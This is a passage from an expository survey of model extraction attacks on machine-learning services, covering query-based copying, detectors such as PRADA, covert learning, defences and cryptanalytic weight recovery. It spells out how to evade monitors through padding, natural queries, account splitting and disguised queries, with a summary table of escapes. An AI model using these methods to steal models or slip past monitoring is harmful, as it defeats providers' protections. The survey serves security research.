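| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| 43 traffic signs | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| 10 animals and vehicles | 71.1% | 53.6% |

Atli and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the number of classes, since a single label out of 200 leaves out more information than a single label out of five. The bird and object results fit this, but the number of classes is only part of the explanation, because the ten-class copy lost 17.5 points while the 43-class copy lost less than one. They also note that commercial services at the time returned a limited list of top answers, up to 20 for Google Cloud Vision, from more than 10,000 possible labels. Copies of such services would probably be less accurate than the laboratory copies.

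A poor choice of pictures can also ruin the attack. When the researchers queried the other four targets with retinal scans, the copies' accuracy fell to between 3.9 and 41.9 per cent. Even the ImageNet pool produced few pictures that the animals-and-vehicles target labelled "horse", and the copy recognised only 79 per cent of horses, compared with the target's 96 per cent.

These results make the attack look weaker than first reported, but Atli and colleagues also argue that the original assumptions gave the attacker too little knowledge, because a real user would normally know what the service is for. Someone copying a bird classifier can collect photographs of birds, which should improve the copy. These queries would also be indistinguishable from a birdwatcher's, so a detector that looks for out-of-place pictures would not flag them. Atli and colleagues conclude that a strong but realistic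 user can copy complex models effectively without being noticed.

### Generating the queries

A user with no suitable pictures can generate them. In data-free extraction, the user trains a second network, the generator, alongside the copy. The generator is trained to produce images on which the outputs of the copy and the target differ as much as possible. These images need not resemble anything recognisable. The user trains the copy on the target's labels for them, then trains the generator to produce new images on which the two models' outputs still differ.

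This takes many queries. To improve the generator, the user needs to know how a slight change to an image would change the target's answer, and can only estimate this by sending more queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that two such attacks, MAZE and DFME, need millions of queries where Knockoff Nets needs thousands. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave DFME 20 million queries to use against a classifier of the same ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

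Under a limit of 10,000 queries a day, sending 100,000 photographs takes ten days, but 20 million generated images take about five and a half years. A data-free attacker therefore has the same reason to open false accounts as someone copying the randomised linear model. Atli and colleagues suggest that providers could make false accounts uneconomic by selling queries only in advance and in large blocks, for example of more than 100,000. But this would shut out customers who need only a few predictions.

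### How much the copy owes to the target

Shafran and colleagues doubted that the target contributes as much to these copies as other researchers had assumed. They divided an attack into the user's existing pictures of the same kind as the target's data, the unrelated pictures the user adds, and the method of choosing among them. Most studies had varied several of these at once, which made it hard to tell what had produced a good result.

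Their simplest attacker had only a random share of the target's training pictures, without the labels. One target classified pictures of animals and vehicles with 95.54 per cent accuracy. An attacker with 10 per cent of its training pictures built a copy with 79.21 per cent accuracy, and an attacker with half of them reached 92.09 per cent. The pattern was similar for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

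The researchers then filled the rest of the query budget, which equalled the size of the original training set, with other pictures. When they used only 1 per cent of the training pictures and filled the remainder with photographs of house numbers, the copy reached 75.33 per cent, although house numbers are unrelated to the classifier's categories, such as frogs and lorries. But a user who already had half the training set gained at most 1.4 per cent from any added pictures.

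Unrelated pictures can help because a model's behaviour on them often follows the same pattern as its behaviour on its real task. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a target that separates two classes along the line y = αx, where only the middle stretch of the line matters for the task. If the line is straight throughout, two queries anywhere are enough to find α. If it bends once on each side of the middle stretch, the user has five numbers to find and needs at least six queries. Most of that effort goes into parts of the line that don't matter, and the user can't tell which parts those are.

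To check this on real models, Shafran and colleagues built a target that returned its real scores when its confidence was above a threshold and consistent but wrong scores otherwise. Copies trained using unrelated images became much less accurate, and some did worse than copies trained only on the user's own share of the training pictures. The target also became less accurate for honest customers, with accuracy falling from 95.5 to 84.1 per cent at one threshold setting. The researchers present the modification as an experiment rather than a defence.

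The researchers trained copies on the target's full scores, on its labels alone, and on the true labels from the original data set. Given the same pictures, the three copies were almost equally accurate and learned at nearly the same speed. Of their results, this one most undermines the usual account of model stealing, because the target was acting as a labelling service. Full scores helped mainly when the user had few relevant pictures, as in the house number test, where labels alone gave 68.14 per cent.

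This result is limited partly because the pictures came from the target's own training set. A network usually fits its training set almost perfectly, so the target's labels would hardly have differed from the true ones. This target would mislabel about one in 20 new pictures. Shafran and colleagues also measured only task accuracy, but a spammer or fraudster may want a copy that makes the same mistakes as the target, which can't be learned from correct labels.

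Researchers still commonly give the attacker relevant data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets as one of its standard attacks and reserves 20 per cent of each data set for the attacker. A copy made this way benefits from examples of the same kind as the target's training data. A real user might have to pay for such examples.

### Paying the target or paying people

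If the target is a labelling service, a user can compare its price with that of human labellers. Suppose the user could train a model on nₕ human labels at a price of pₕ each, or on n_q queries at p_q each. Leaving aside the cost of collecting pictures, querying is cheaper when

p_q < pₕ · nₕ / n_q.

Shafran and colleagues calculated that, at 2024 prices, labelling the 60,000 pictures in the animals-and-vehicles data set would cost $2,000 through Google, or $2,400 through Amazon at four cents each. The table uses Amazon's price. Its second row applies the same formula to the number of queries that Atli and colleagues used.

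| Attack | Queries | Querying is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|
| One query for each picture in the data set | 60,000 | 4 cents per query |
| Knockoff Nets | 100,000 | 2.4 cents per query |
| Data-free extraction | 20 million | 0.012 cents per query |

Shafran and colleagues also consider a user who needs only 5 per cent of the pictures, and calculate that this user's 3,000 queries would break even at 80 cents each. But this calculation compares the cost of 3,000 queries with the cost of 60,000 human labels. The user could have people label the same 3,000 pictures for $120 and, according to the paper's findings, get a model as good as the copy, so the fair break-even price is still four cents. The copy would also be far less accurate than the target, since even 10 per cent of the pictures gave an accuracy of only 79.21 per cent.

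Shafran and colleagues conclude that the practical threat is often exaggerated because the attacker's costs are comparable to the victim's, but this depends on the price of a query. At Amazon's 2016 rate for simple models, 60,000 queries would cost $6, while the same number of human labels at four cents each would cost $2,400. A closer comparison is the image-analysis service that Orekondy and colleagues copied for $30, which would buy only 750 human labels. A user who already has relevant pictures can therefore save a great deal by querying, even if the target only labels them. Data-free extraction saves much less, if anything. Its 20 million queries would cost $2,000 at Amazon's rate and $10,000 at Google's minimum rate of the time, about four times the price of the human labels.

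Querying a model for labels saves the most money where human labels are expensive. Shafran and colleagues give the example of medical data, which experts have to label. But copying with ordinary photographs also worked worst on the retinal classifier, where the copy's accuracy was 53.5 per cent against the target's 71.1 per cent. A user who wanted a better copy would probably need retinal scans, which are much harder to collect than photographs of birds.

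## Telling an extracting user from an ordinary one

A provider that can't stop valid queries from revealing its model might still try to use patterns in users' queries to recognise those who are copying it. It could then block them, slow them down or give them worse answers, and leave its other customers alone.

### Measuring the distances between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, built a detector of this kind, which they believed was the first to work for any type of model. They started from the fact that the distances between random points in a box roughly follow a normal distribution, and they expected the distances between an honest customer's inputs to follow much the same pattern.

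An extractor who makes artificial queries also controls the distances between them. In the attack by Papernot and colleagues, for example, the user shifts every pixel of a picture by 0.1. With 28 by 28 pixels, the new picture lies 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 units from the original, if we ignore pixels that are already fully black or white. Over thousands of such queries, the distances form a spike at one value instead of a bell curve.

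For each new picture, PRADA finds the distance to the closest earlier picture that the same user sent and the target put in the same class. To save memory, it stores only earlier pictures that lie reasonably far apart. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that are over three standard deviations from the average and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test to the rest. The test computes

W = (a₁x₍₁₎ + … + aₙx₍ₙ₎)² / ((x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²),

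where x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎ are the distances in order of size, x̄ is their average, and the constants a₁ to aₙ reflect how values from a normal distribution would be spaced. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the distances don't follow a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ, which the provider sets.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a classifier of handwritten digits and a classifier of 43 traffic signs. The table shows how many queries each attack had made when PRADA detected it.

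| Attack | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Signs, δ = 0.87 | Signs, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts (Papernot and colleagues) | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Larger shifts in several directions | 130 | missed | 440 |
| Colour attack | not tested | 550 | 440 |
| Random points, then a search for the decision boundary | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |

The first three attacks began with ten natural pictures per class, a total of 100 digits or 430 signs. PRADA therefore usually caught them within about 30 queries of the switch to artificial pictures. The last attack began with 5,000 pictures of random noise, and PRADA raised no alarm until the boundary search started. This is expected, because the distances between random pictures follow a bell curve. The PRADA paper also uses random pictures as one of its examples of honest traffic.

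### False alarms and padding

Juuti and colleagues measured false alarms by simulating honest customers who sent 6,000 pictures each. They divided each customer's queries into groups of 50 and counted the groups in which PRADA raised an alarm. It raised none for the digits at δ = 0.96 or for the signs at δ = 0.87, but at 0.87 it missed the attack with larger shifts. With the threshold raised to 0.94, it caught that attack and raised false alarms in 0.1 per cent of the groups.

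At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per group of 50 queries, a customer who sends 6,000 queries, or 120 groups, would set off an average of 0.12 false alarms. A provider with 1,000 such customers and one extractor would have about 120 false alarms to sort through.

The 0.1 per cent also leaves out the hardest case, a self-driving car that photographs the same road sign repeatedly as it approaches. The pictures in one series are very similar, while pictures from different series are not, so the distances don't follow a bell curve. At δ = 0.94 this traffic caused many false alarms. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting. The consequences of a false alarm also depend on how the provider responds. Among other responses, they suggest misleading a suspected extractor by returning the target model's second or third most likely label, which would be dangerous if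 the flagged user were a self-driving car.

An extractor who knows about the test can evade it by padding the attack with dummy queries chosen to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that 1,600 attack queries on the digit classifier would need at least 14,274 dummies. Across all the attacks, padding added between three and ten times the original number of queries. The true number is probably higher, because they calculated which distances the dummies should have without producing the pictures. When they tried to make such pictures by adding random noise, PRADA still detected the attack. But 14,274 queries would have cost only $1.43 at Amazon's 2016 rate, so the need for padding is a serious obstacle only where queries are expensive or limited.

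### When the extractor sends natural pictures

PRADA was designed for an extractor who has only a few natural pictures and must make the rest. A user of Knockoff Nets draws photographs at random from a large public collection, so the distances between them vary naturally, as they would for an ordinary customer. *D-ADD* applied PRADA's test to Knockoff Nets queries and found it insensitive to them. The paper also considers PRADA unsuitable against data-free attacks such as DFME.

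All four researchers behind PRADA soon worked on this problem themselves. *Stealing Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019), a summary of their study of Knockoff Nets, contrasts that attack's 100,000 ImageNet photographs with the small number that PRADA allows the attacker. The copies reached 74 per cent of their targets' performance on average.

Checking for out-of-place photographs doesn't help against someone who sends a bird classifier photographs of birds. Such a user may differ from a birdwatcher only in how they use the answers, and the provider can't see that use.

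The point can be made precise. For any test of a user's queries,

P(alarm | extractor) − P(alarm | customer) ≤ D,

where D is the total variation distance between the two kinds of traffic. This is the largest possible gap between the probability that an extractor's queries show some pattern and the probability that a customer's do. If D is 0.05, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of customers can catch at most 6 per cent of extractors. If D is zero, it does no better than flagging accounts at random.

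Extractors seem to face a trade-off, since carefully chosen queries reveal more about the target but look less like a customer's. Cryptographers have found cases in which a user can avoid this trade-off because no practical test can distinguish the extracting queries from ordinary ones.

### Queries that only look random

In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) imagine a biologist who experiments on molecules in a laboratory where anyone can watch. She wants to learn what makes a molecule active without letting her observers learn it or even find out which hypotheses she is considering. An extractor whose queries pass through a monitor is in a similar position.

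A covert learning algorithm must satisfy two conditions, completeness and privacy. Completeness requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's model has an error no more than ε above that of the best model in the class she chose. Privacy requires that an efficient program, the simulator, can produce a fake record of queries and answers from only randomly drawn inputs and their labels. No efficient observer must be able to tell this record from a real one. An observer therefore can't work out anything by watching the learner that they couldn't have worked out from random examples.

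The method relies on learning parity with noise. A parity function, written ⟨k, x⟩, returns 1 if an odd number of certain bits of its input x are 1, and k marks which bits count. With correct labels, k can be found by solving linear equations, using roughly as many random examples as there are bits. If some labels are wrong, combining the equations compounds the errors, and nobody knows an efficient method. Cryptographers assume that none exists, which implies that the noisy labels are indistinguishable from coin flips to anyone who doesn't know k.

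The problem is easy for someone who can choose the inputs. They send an input with a single 1, and the answer shows whether that bit counts. Repeating the query takes care of the noise. But a monitor would quickly notice a series of inputs with a single 1 in each, so Canetti and Karchmer disguise these queries. The user first sends n random inputs, which form the columns of a matrix X. To ask a revealing query q, the user then sends

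q̂ = Xs ⊕ e ⊕ q,

where ⊕ means adding bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0. The secret s selects a few of the random inputs to add together, and e flips a few bits at random. The mask Xs ⊕ e is itself a set of noisy parity labels, so under the assumption both it and the disguised query look random.

Suppose the target returns the parity of the second and third bits of a four-bit input, and the user wants to know whether the second bit affects the output. The user can find out by querying 0100.

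| Step | Bits | Target's answer |
|---|---|---|
| First selected random input | 1101 | 1 |
| Second selected random input | 0111 | 0 |
| Sum of the two | 1010 | |
| After flipping the last bit | 1011 | |
| After adding 0100, sent to the target | 1111 | 0 |

The user adds the three answers, 1 + 0 + 0, and gets 1, so the target uses the second bit. The monitor has seen the same answers but doesn't know which of the random inputs to add. The flipped bit didn't affect the result because the target ignores the last bit, but flipping the second bit instead would have given the wrong result.

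Such errors are common. Canetti and Karchmer prove only that each decoded answer is right with probability above 0.501, so the user repeats everything with new masks and takes a majority vote. If a target has 100 input bits, only ten of which affect the label, and gives a wrong label one time in ten, a standard statistical bound shows that about 28 million queries are enough to determine every bit with 99 per cent confidence. Without the disguise, 2,900 are enough. At Amazon's 2016 rate, the disguise raises the price from 29 cents to $2,800. A determined monitor could still see through masks of only 100 bits, and longer ones would cost more.

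Canetti and Karchmer extend the method to decision trees whose size is at most polynomial in the number of yes-or-no features. This requires the stronger assumption that even algorithms somewhat faster than exponential time can't solve the noisy parity problem. Because the user can no longer decode each answer separately, they combine many answers to find small groups of features whose parity is correlated with the target's output, then build a copy from those groups.

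### A limit on detectors with guarantees

In 2023 Karchmer used covert learning to prove a limit on observational defences, his term for defences that try to detect extraction by analysing a user's queries. A provider would want such a defence to be complete, meaning that honest customers can use the model freely, and sound, meaning that it catches extractors before they can reconstruct the model.

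Queries can look like random examples without being random, so a monitor that admits only random-looking queries may not force an extractor to learn from random examples. Such monitoring had offered some hope as a defence because some models are thought to be hard to learn from random examples.

The argument starts with a complete monitor, which admits an honest customer whose inputs are random draws. A covert learner then queries the same model. If the monitor stopped the learner noticeably more often than the customer, it would efficiently distinguish a real record from a simulated one, and could therefore be used to solve the noisy parity problem. The argument assumes that this problem has no efficient solution, so the learner gets through about as often as the customer and finishes with an accurate copy. Therefore no efficient monitor, whatever its threshold or statistical test, can be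 both complete and sound for every model that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute.

The theorem is little help in predicting whether a particular detector will catch a particular attack. PRADA caught the artificial pictures it was tested on, and a user without a covert learning algorithm gains nothing from knowing that one exists for decision trees. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025), which Karchmer co-wrote, reports that researchers have made little progress on new algorithms in the original framework. The available algorithms cover parities and trees, not deep image classifiers.

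The inputs are also unrealistic, because every feature in Canetti and Karchmer's results for trees is an independent coin flip. Random answers on a loan application might describe a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment, and a bank's monitor could reasonably reject them. Karchmer extended the attack to features that take some values more often than others, but the features still had to be independent, and the model could depend on only very few of them.

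Extractors need covert learning only when random examples are not enough to learn the target efficiently. For many models, random examples are enough, so a user can send ordinary inputs, as with Knockoff Nets, and a detector has nothing unusual to find.

### Altering the scores

A provider that can't identify extractors reliably can apply a defence to every user. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) divides defences against extraction into those that limit the information in each answer and those that test later whether a suspect model is a copy. *Model Privacy* (2025) argues that many proposals lack a theoretical foundation and standard evaluation criteria, which makes their results hard to compare.

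Rounding the scores limits the information they give, regardless of how the user will train the copy. Prediction poisoning, which Orekondy and colleagues proposed in 2020, aims to disrupt the training itself. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* describes the server as changing the scores by a limited amount to spoil the copy's gradient, which determines how the copy's parameters are adjusted.

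Suppose a bird classifier scores a photograph 0.60 for gull, 0.35 for tern and 0.05 for owl, and the copy being trained on those scores currently gives each bird one third. With the loss function used in Knockoff Nets, training pushes each of the copy's logits in proportion to the classifier's score minus the copy's.

| | Gull | Tern | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Push on the copy | +0.27 | +0.02 | −0.28 |
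| Altered score | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Push on the copy | +0.27 | −0.28 | +0.02 |

A copy trained on the altered scores learns that the bird looks more like an owl than a tern. A customer who wants only the bird's name still gets "gull", but the scores mislead a customer who uses the second choice.

An extractor can get around poisoned scores by discarding them and training only on the top label, such as "gull". *D-ADD* says that changes which preserve the top label offer almost no protection against attacks that use only labels. Such changes can therefore do no more against a careful user than withholding the scores would. Atli and colleagues' copy of a bird classifier was much worse without the scores, but their copy of a traffic sign classifier was barely affected, so poisoning could be useful for some services and nearly useless for others.

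A provider can also change the labels it returns, at the risk of hurting customers more than extractors. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* illustrates this risk with a simple target that divides three-dimensional space with a plane. In one simulation, customers received the target's true label 86 per cent of the time, yet a copy trained on the altered labels agreed with the target 92 per cent of the time, because the errors were spread symmetrically and largely cancelled out in training. In another simulation, the figures were 98 per cent for customers and 90 per cent for the copy. That result is better for the provider, but the extractor's queries fell mostly on one side of the plane, and a real extractor would have no reason to choose such poor queries.

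The same paper replots published results for a defence that flips labels at random near the decision boundary. After 1,000 queries, customers got the right label about 90 per cent of the time, and the copy was right about 62 per cent. The paper attributes the copy's poor performance at this stage to a lack of data, so the gap doesn't measure the defence's effect alone.

An extractor may also learn from altered answers that the provider is suspicious. Canetti and Karchmer describe a version of covert learning designed for cases where an intermediary may tamper with the replies. The learner already has some correctly labelled examples and mixes them with the disguised queries. The intermediary can't tell which queries are tests, so altering any replies risks discovery. A learner who detects tampering can stop before spending more money on bad data, but still doesn't have a copy of the model.

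### Charging in computing time

A provider could also make extraction require more computation without changing the answers. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making users solve a computational puzzle before they receive an answer. The puzzle takes effort to solve but almost none to check. Its difficulty depends on how much information the user's queries have extracted, so ordinary customers should get easy puzzles and extractors hard ones.

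A typical puzzle asks for a number that, when combined with a given string and put through a scrambling function, produces an output starting with a certain number of zero bits. The only known way to find one is trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the average number of attempts, so twenty zeros take about a million and thirty take about a billion. Solving the puzzle delays honest customers and uses some electricity, which matters more on a phone than on a server.

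How much this deters an extractor depends on the price of computing. If a machine costs five cents an hour, solving a one-second puzzle for each of 100,000 photographs adds $1.39 to the cost of a Knockoff Nets attack. Puzzles that take 100 seconds each add $139, still much less than the $2,400 it would cost to have people label 60,000 pictures. Few customers would wait 100 seconds for an answer.

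The provider still needs a way to tell extracting users from ordinary ones. An active learner who keeps asking about points near the decision boundary may stand out, but a query from an extractor who sends ordinary photographs of birds reveals about as much as one from a birdwatcher. In that case, the puzzles delay users according to how many queries they send, including honest customers who send many. One advantage of puzzles over blocking is that an honest customer mistaken for an extractor is delayed but keeps access.

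### Proving the copying afterwards

A provider can instead wait until a suspicious model appears on the market, and can prepare for this by watermarking the target. To do so, the provider trains the target to give unusual answers to secret inputs, called triggers. For example, the target might label any picture of a gull with a small yellow square in the corner as an owl. If the provider later sends these pictures to a rival's model and it also answers "owl", the rival probably copied the target.

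This evidence can be strong. Suppose there are 50 triggers, and an unrelated model would give the planted answer to each one with a probability of one in ten, independently of the others. The chance that it would give at least 20 planted answers is about one in 40 million. A copy could therefore be identified even if it gave the planted answer to only 20 of the 50 triggers.

Watermarking works best when someone steals the model's file, because the stolen model contains the watermark. An extractor trains a new model instead, and if they never send a picture with the trigger, such as a yellow square, the copy can't learn the planted answer. Some researchers have tried to tie the watermark more closely to the features the target uses for its normal task, so that a copy will learn both. Watermarking affects customers little as long as the triggers are rare, although the target has to use some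 of its capacity to learn deliberate mistakes.

Dataset inference needs no planted answers, so it leaves the target and its answers unchanged. Models tend to be more certain about examples they were trained on than about similar new ones, and a copy may inherit some of this difference. The owner compares the suspect model's behaviour on the target's training examples and on comparable examples that were not used to train the target. A consistent difference suggests that the suspect was derived from the owner's data. The evidence is weaker if the training data was public, because a competitor could have trained on it independently.

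Neither method prevents copying. Both require the owner to find and query the suspect model, so they are most useful against a thief who sells access to the copy. A spammer who uses a private copy to test messages will probably never be discovered this way.

### One user with many accounts

PRADA examines each account separately and doesn't run its test until it has more than 100 distances. An extractor can therefore send 1,600 artificial pictures from 16 accounts, 100 from each, without being tested. Spreading queries across accounts like this is called a Sybil attack, and Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that enough accounts will defeat the detector.

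An extractor can evade any defence that keeps a record for each account by spreading queries over many accounts. If an account can send t queries before the defence reacts, an attack of q queries needs about q / t accounts. The defence therefore adds roughly q / t times the cost of opening an account to the cost of the attack. That cost is almost nothing if an account requires only an email address, but considerable if it requires a verified company with a bank account. Stricter checks raise the cost for extractors but also turn away some honest customers.

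Puzzles can even encourage users to split their extraction across accounts. Suppose the work required of an account rises with the square of the information it has extracted. One account that extracts 100 units must do 10,000 units of work, but 100 accounts that extract one unit each do only 100 units of work in total. Making the work proportional to the information extracted removes this advantage, but then heavy users do no more work per unit of information than light ones.

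The provider could combine the records of different accounts, but it would first have to know which accounts belong to the same user. A thousand ordinary users and one extractor with a thousand accounts can produce much the same traffic. Holmgren and Jawale (2023), in *Locally Covert Learning*, study a related problem in which a learner divides queries among k servers to limit what any k − 1 of them can learn by pooling their records. For any fixed k, they give an efficient method for functions built from a few parities. If the servers are treated as accounts, the result suggests that a provider could link all but one of an extractor's accounts and still learn little about what the extractor was after.

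Splitting queries across accounts does not help against altered answers, which are the same for every account, or against watermarks, which the owner looks for in the finished copy. Where splitting does help, the provider faces a user who is breaking the protocol rules by opening extra accounts to avoid a limit. A user with enough natural pictures can often copy the target from a single account without breaking any rules. A detector like PRADA therefore gives users a reason to break the rules that they didn't have on an unmonitored service, but mainly if they depend on artificial queries.

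The table sets out what each defence assumes about the user and how a user can escape it.

| Defence | What it assumes about the user | How the user can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA's distance test | Has few natural pictures, makes the rest artificially, and uses one account | Send natural pictures, add dummy queries, or split the attack between accounts |
| A query monitor with a guarantee | Cannot make revealing queries look like random ones | Use covert learning, where an algorithm exists for the type of model |
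| Altered scores with the top label preserved | Trains on the scores as received | Train on the top label alone |
| Altered labels | Cannot average out the errors | Send more queries, spread evenly across the classes |
| Puzzles that get harder | Sends unusually revealing queries and finds computing time and new accounts expensive | Send ordinary inputs, rent computers, or split the attack between accounts |
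| Watermark | Sends queries that pass the planted answers on to the copy, then lets others query it | Send inputs unrelated to the triggers, or keep the copy private |
| Dataset inference | Makes a copy that inherits traces of the private training data, then lets others query it | Keep the copy private |

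## Recovering exact parameters, from small networks to a production language model

The copies of image classifiers were approximate, and the equation-solving method used in 2016 gave exact copies only of much simpler models. Researchers have since found other ways to recover neural network parameters directly, first from small networks in the laboratory and later from OpenAI's commercial language models.

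### Finding a neuron by its bend

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) compared a neural network to a cipher, which scrambles messages with a secret key. The network's weights correspond to the key. Cryptographers test a cipher by letting an attacker choose messages and study the results, and they spent decades learning to design ciphers that withstand this test. Developers train networks only to be accurate, so the researchers thought it would be very surprising if networks were not vulnerable.

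Their attack depends on the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and returns 0 for all others. Each neuron in a ReLU network adds up its weighted inputs and an offset, then applies ReLU to the total. This makes the network piecewise linear. If a user moves the input along a straight line, the output also follows a straight line and bends only when a neuron switches on or off.

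Suppose the hidden network is

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1).

The user keeps x₂ at 0 and tries four values of x₁.

| x₁ | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The first two outputs lie on the line y = 0 and the last two on the line y = 6x₁ − 3. These lines meet at x₁ = 0.5, so the user expects a bend at the point (0.5, 0). A query there returns 0, as predicted. A different output would have meant more than one bend in between.

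Next the user measures the slopes on each side of the bend. On the left, the output doesn't change with x₁ or x₂. On the right, it rises by 6 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 3 for each unit of x₂. The change in slope is (6, −3), so the neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The total inside the ReLU must be 0 at the bend. Taking the weights as 2 and −1 gives 2 × 0.5 − 0 + b = 0, so the offset b is −1.

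The user can't tell how the network splits the scale between its layers. It might compute 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1), 6 · ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5) or ReLU(6x₁ − 3x₂ − 3). All three give the same output for every input, so the user can pick any positive scale for the neuron and adjust the next layer to match.

The sign does matter, because 3 · ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 1) bends in the same place and by the same amount but is active on the opposite side. In this example, the flat side shows where the neuron is off. In a larger network, other neurons contribute slopes on both sides, so usually neither side is flat.

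### From one neuron to a whole network

In a network with several layers, the user finds bends from all of them mixed together. The user works out the weights at each bend as if that bend came from the first layer. Bends from the same first-layer neuron all give the same weights, while bends from deeper neurons give inconsistent answers, which the user discards. Once the user knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way.

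Deeper layers are harder to recover because the user can't set their inputs freely. On average, half the neurons in the previous layer output zero on a given query, and the user can't measure a weight when its input is zero. The user therefore has to combine measurements from several bends to recover each neuron's weights. Errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. They solved this by finding more bends for each neuron and recalculating its weights before starting on the next layer.

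Finding the signs was the slowest part. If each layer is sufficiently narrower than the one before, the user can find one input that nudges a single neuron up and another that nudges it down, and only the upward nudge changes the output. For other networks, the researchers had to try every combination of signs in a layer. A layer of 10 neurons has 1,024 combinations, one of 20 has about a million, and one of 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

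The table shows results for five of the attacked networks. The last column gives an upper bound on how far the copy's output could differ from the target's.

| Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, 10 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 784 | 32 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
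| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

The largest network was trained to recognise handwritten digits, and extracting it took less than an hour. At Amazon's 2016 rate, three million queries would cost about $300. The copies are functionally equivalent to their targets for almost any practical purpose, whereas Jagielski and colleagues' trained copy of a clothing classifier reached only 93.4 per cent fidelity. However, all the networks with more than one hidden layer were tiny.

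### Larger networks and label-only access

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to try every combination of signs. Starting at a bend, the user changes the input slightly in a direction that affects one neuron much more than the others. If this turns the neuron on, the change reaches the output, but if it turns the neuron off, the ReLU blocks the change. The user compares opposite directions, and the one that changes the output more is probably the "on" side. Other neurons also react a little, so a single comparison can be wrong, but about 200 comparisons were usually enough.

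This method's running time is polynomial, growing as a fixed power of the number of neurons instead of doubling with each one. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found all 2,048 signs in a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. They demonstrated only this sign recovery on the large network, and relied on the 2020 method for the weights themselves.

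These attacks need the network's numerical outputs, and the 2020 paper listed returning only labels as one defence that would easily stop its attack. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) showed how to extract a network from labels alone. A user who sees only labels can't detect most bends, because the label is "dog" on both sides. But the user can find the decision boundary between "dog" and "car" by binary search and then follow it. The boundary is straight until it reaches a point where a neuron switches, and it changes direction there.

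Suppose a model answers "yes" when 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) is greater than x₂. The boundary is the line x₂ = 0 where x₁ < 0.5, and the line x₂ = 1.5x₁ − 0.75 where x₁ > 0.5. The two lines meet in a corner at (0.5, 0), the same bend as before. This corner gives the user one point on the line where the neuron switches. In a larger network, a second corner made by the same neuron would determine the whole line.

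With this method, the researchers recovered 935,370 parameters from a network with four hidden layers that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Recovering the weights took about 16 hours and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours on a 256-core machine. An earlier label-only attack by Chen and colleagues had handled networks of at most four neurons.

The test was easier than a real attack, though. For each layer, the researchers assumed they had recovered the earlier ones perfectly. They calculated the slopes of the boundary from the network itself, whereas a real user would have to measure them with queries. They also excluded the time needed to group the corners by neuron, a step that could take weeks if done naively. They left a complete black-box attack to future work.

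Some neurons also switch so rarely that a user may never see their corners. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues found several of these "almost dead" neurons in their own network and needed a very large number of corners to recover the last few weights. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) argues that such neurons become exponentially harder to observe as networks get deeper, and that label-only extraction is therefore not always polynomial.

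Newer work has moved closer to complete attacks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports black-box, label-only attacks on a fully connected network and on LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s. On a larger network with 3,072 inputs, the attack was only partly black-box. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) also aims to carry out a label-only attack from queries to finished copy.

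### Guessing the architecture

All the attacks described so far assume that the user knows how many layers the target has and how many neurons are in each. Providers of commercial models often keep these numbers secret. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* that a user can work out these numbers during the attack, provided the service returns raw outputs.

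To find how many neurons a layer has, the user guesses one, then two, then three, and runs part of the extraction for each guess. If the layer has 20 neurons and the user guesses 23, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros, because the three extra neurons don't exist and nothing in the next layer depends on them. If the guess is 20 or lower, no such zeros appear. The user can also check the guess with the test for signs, because nudging a neuron up and down leaves the output unchanged in exactly one direction if the guess is right, but changes it in both directions if the guess is too low.

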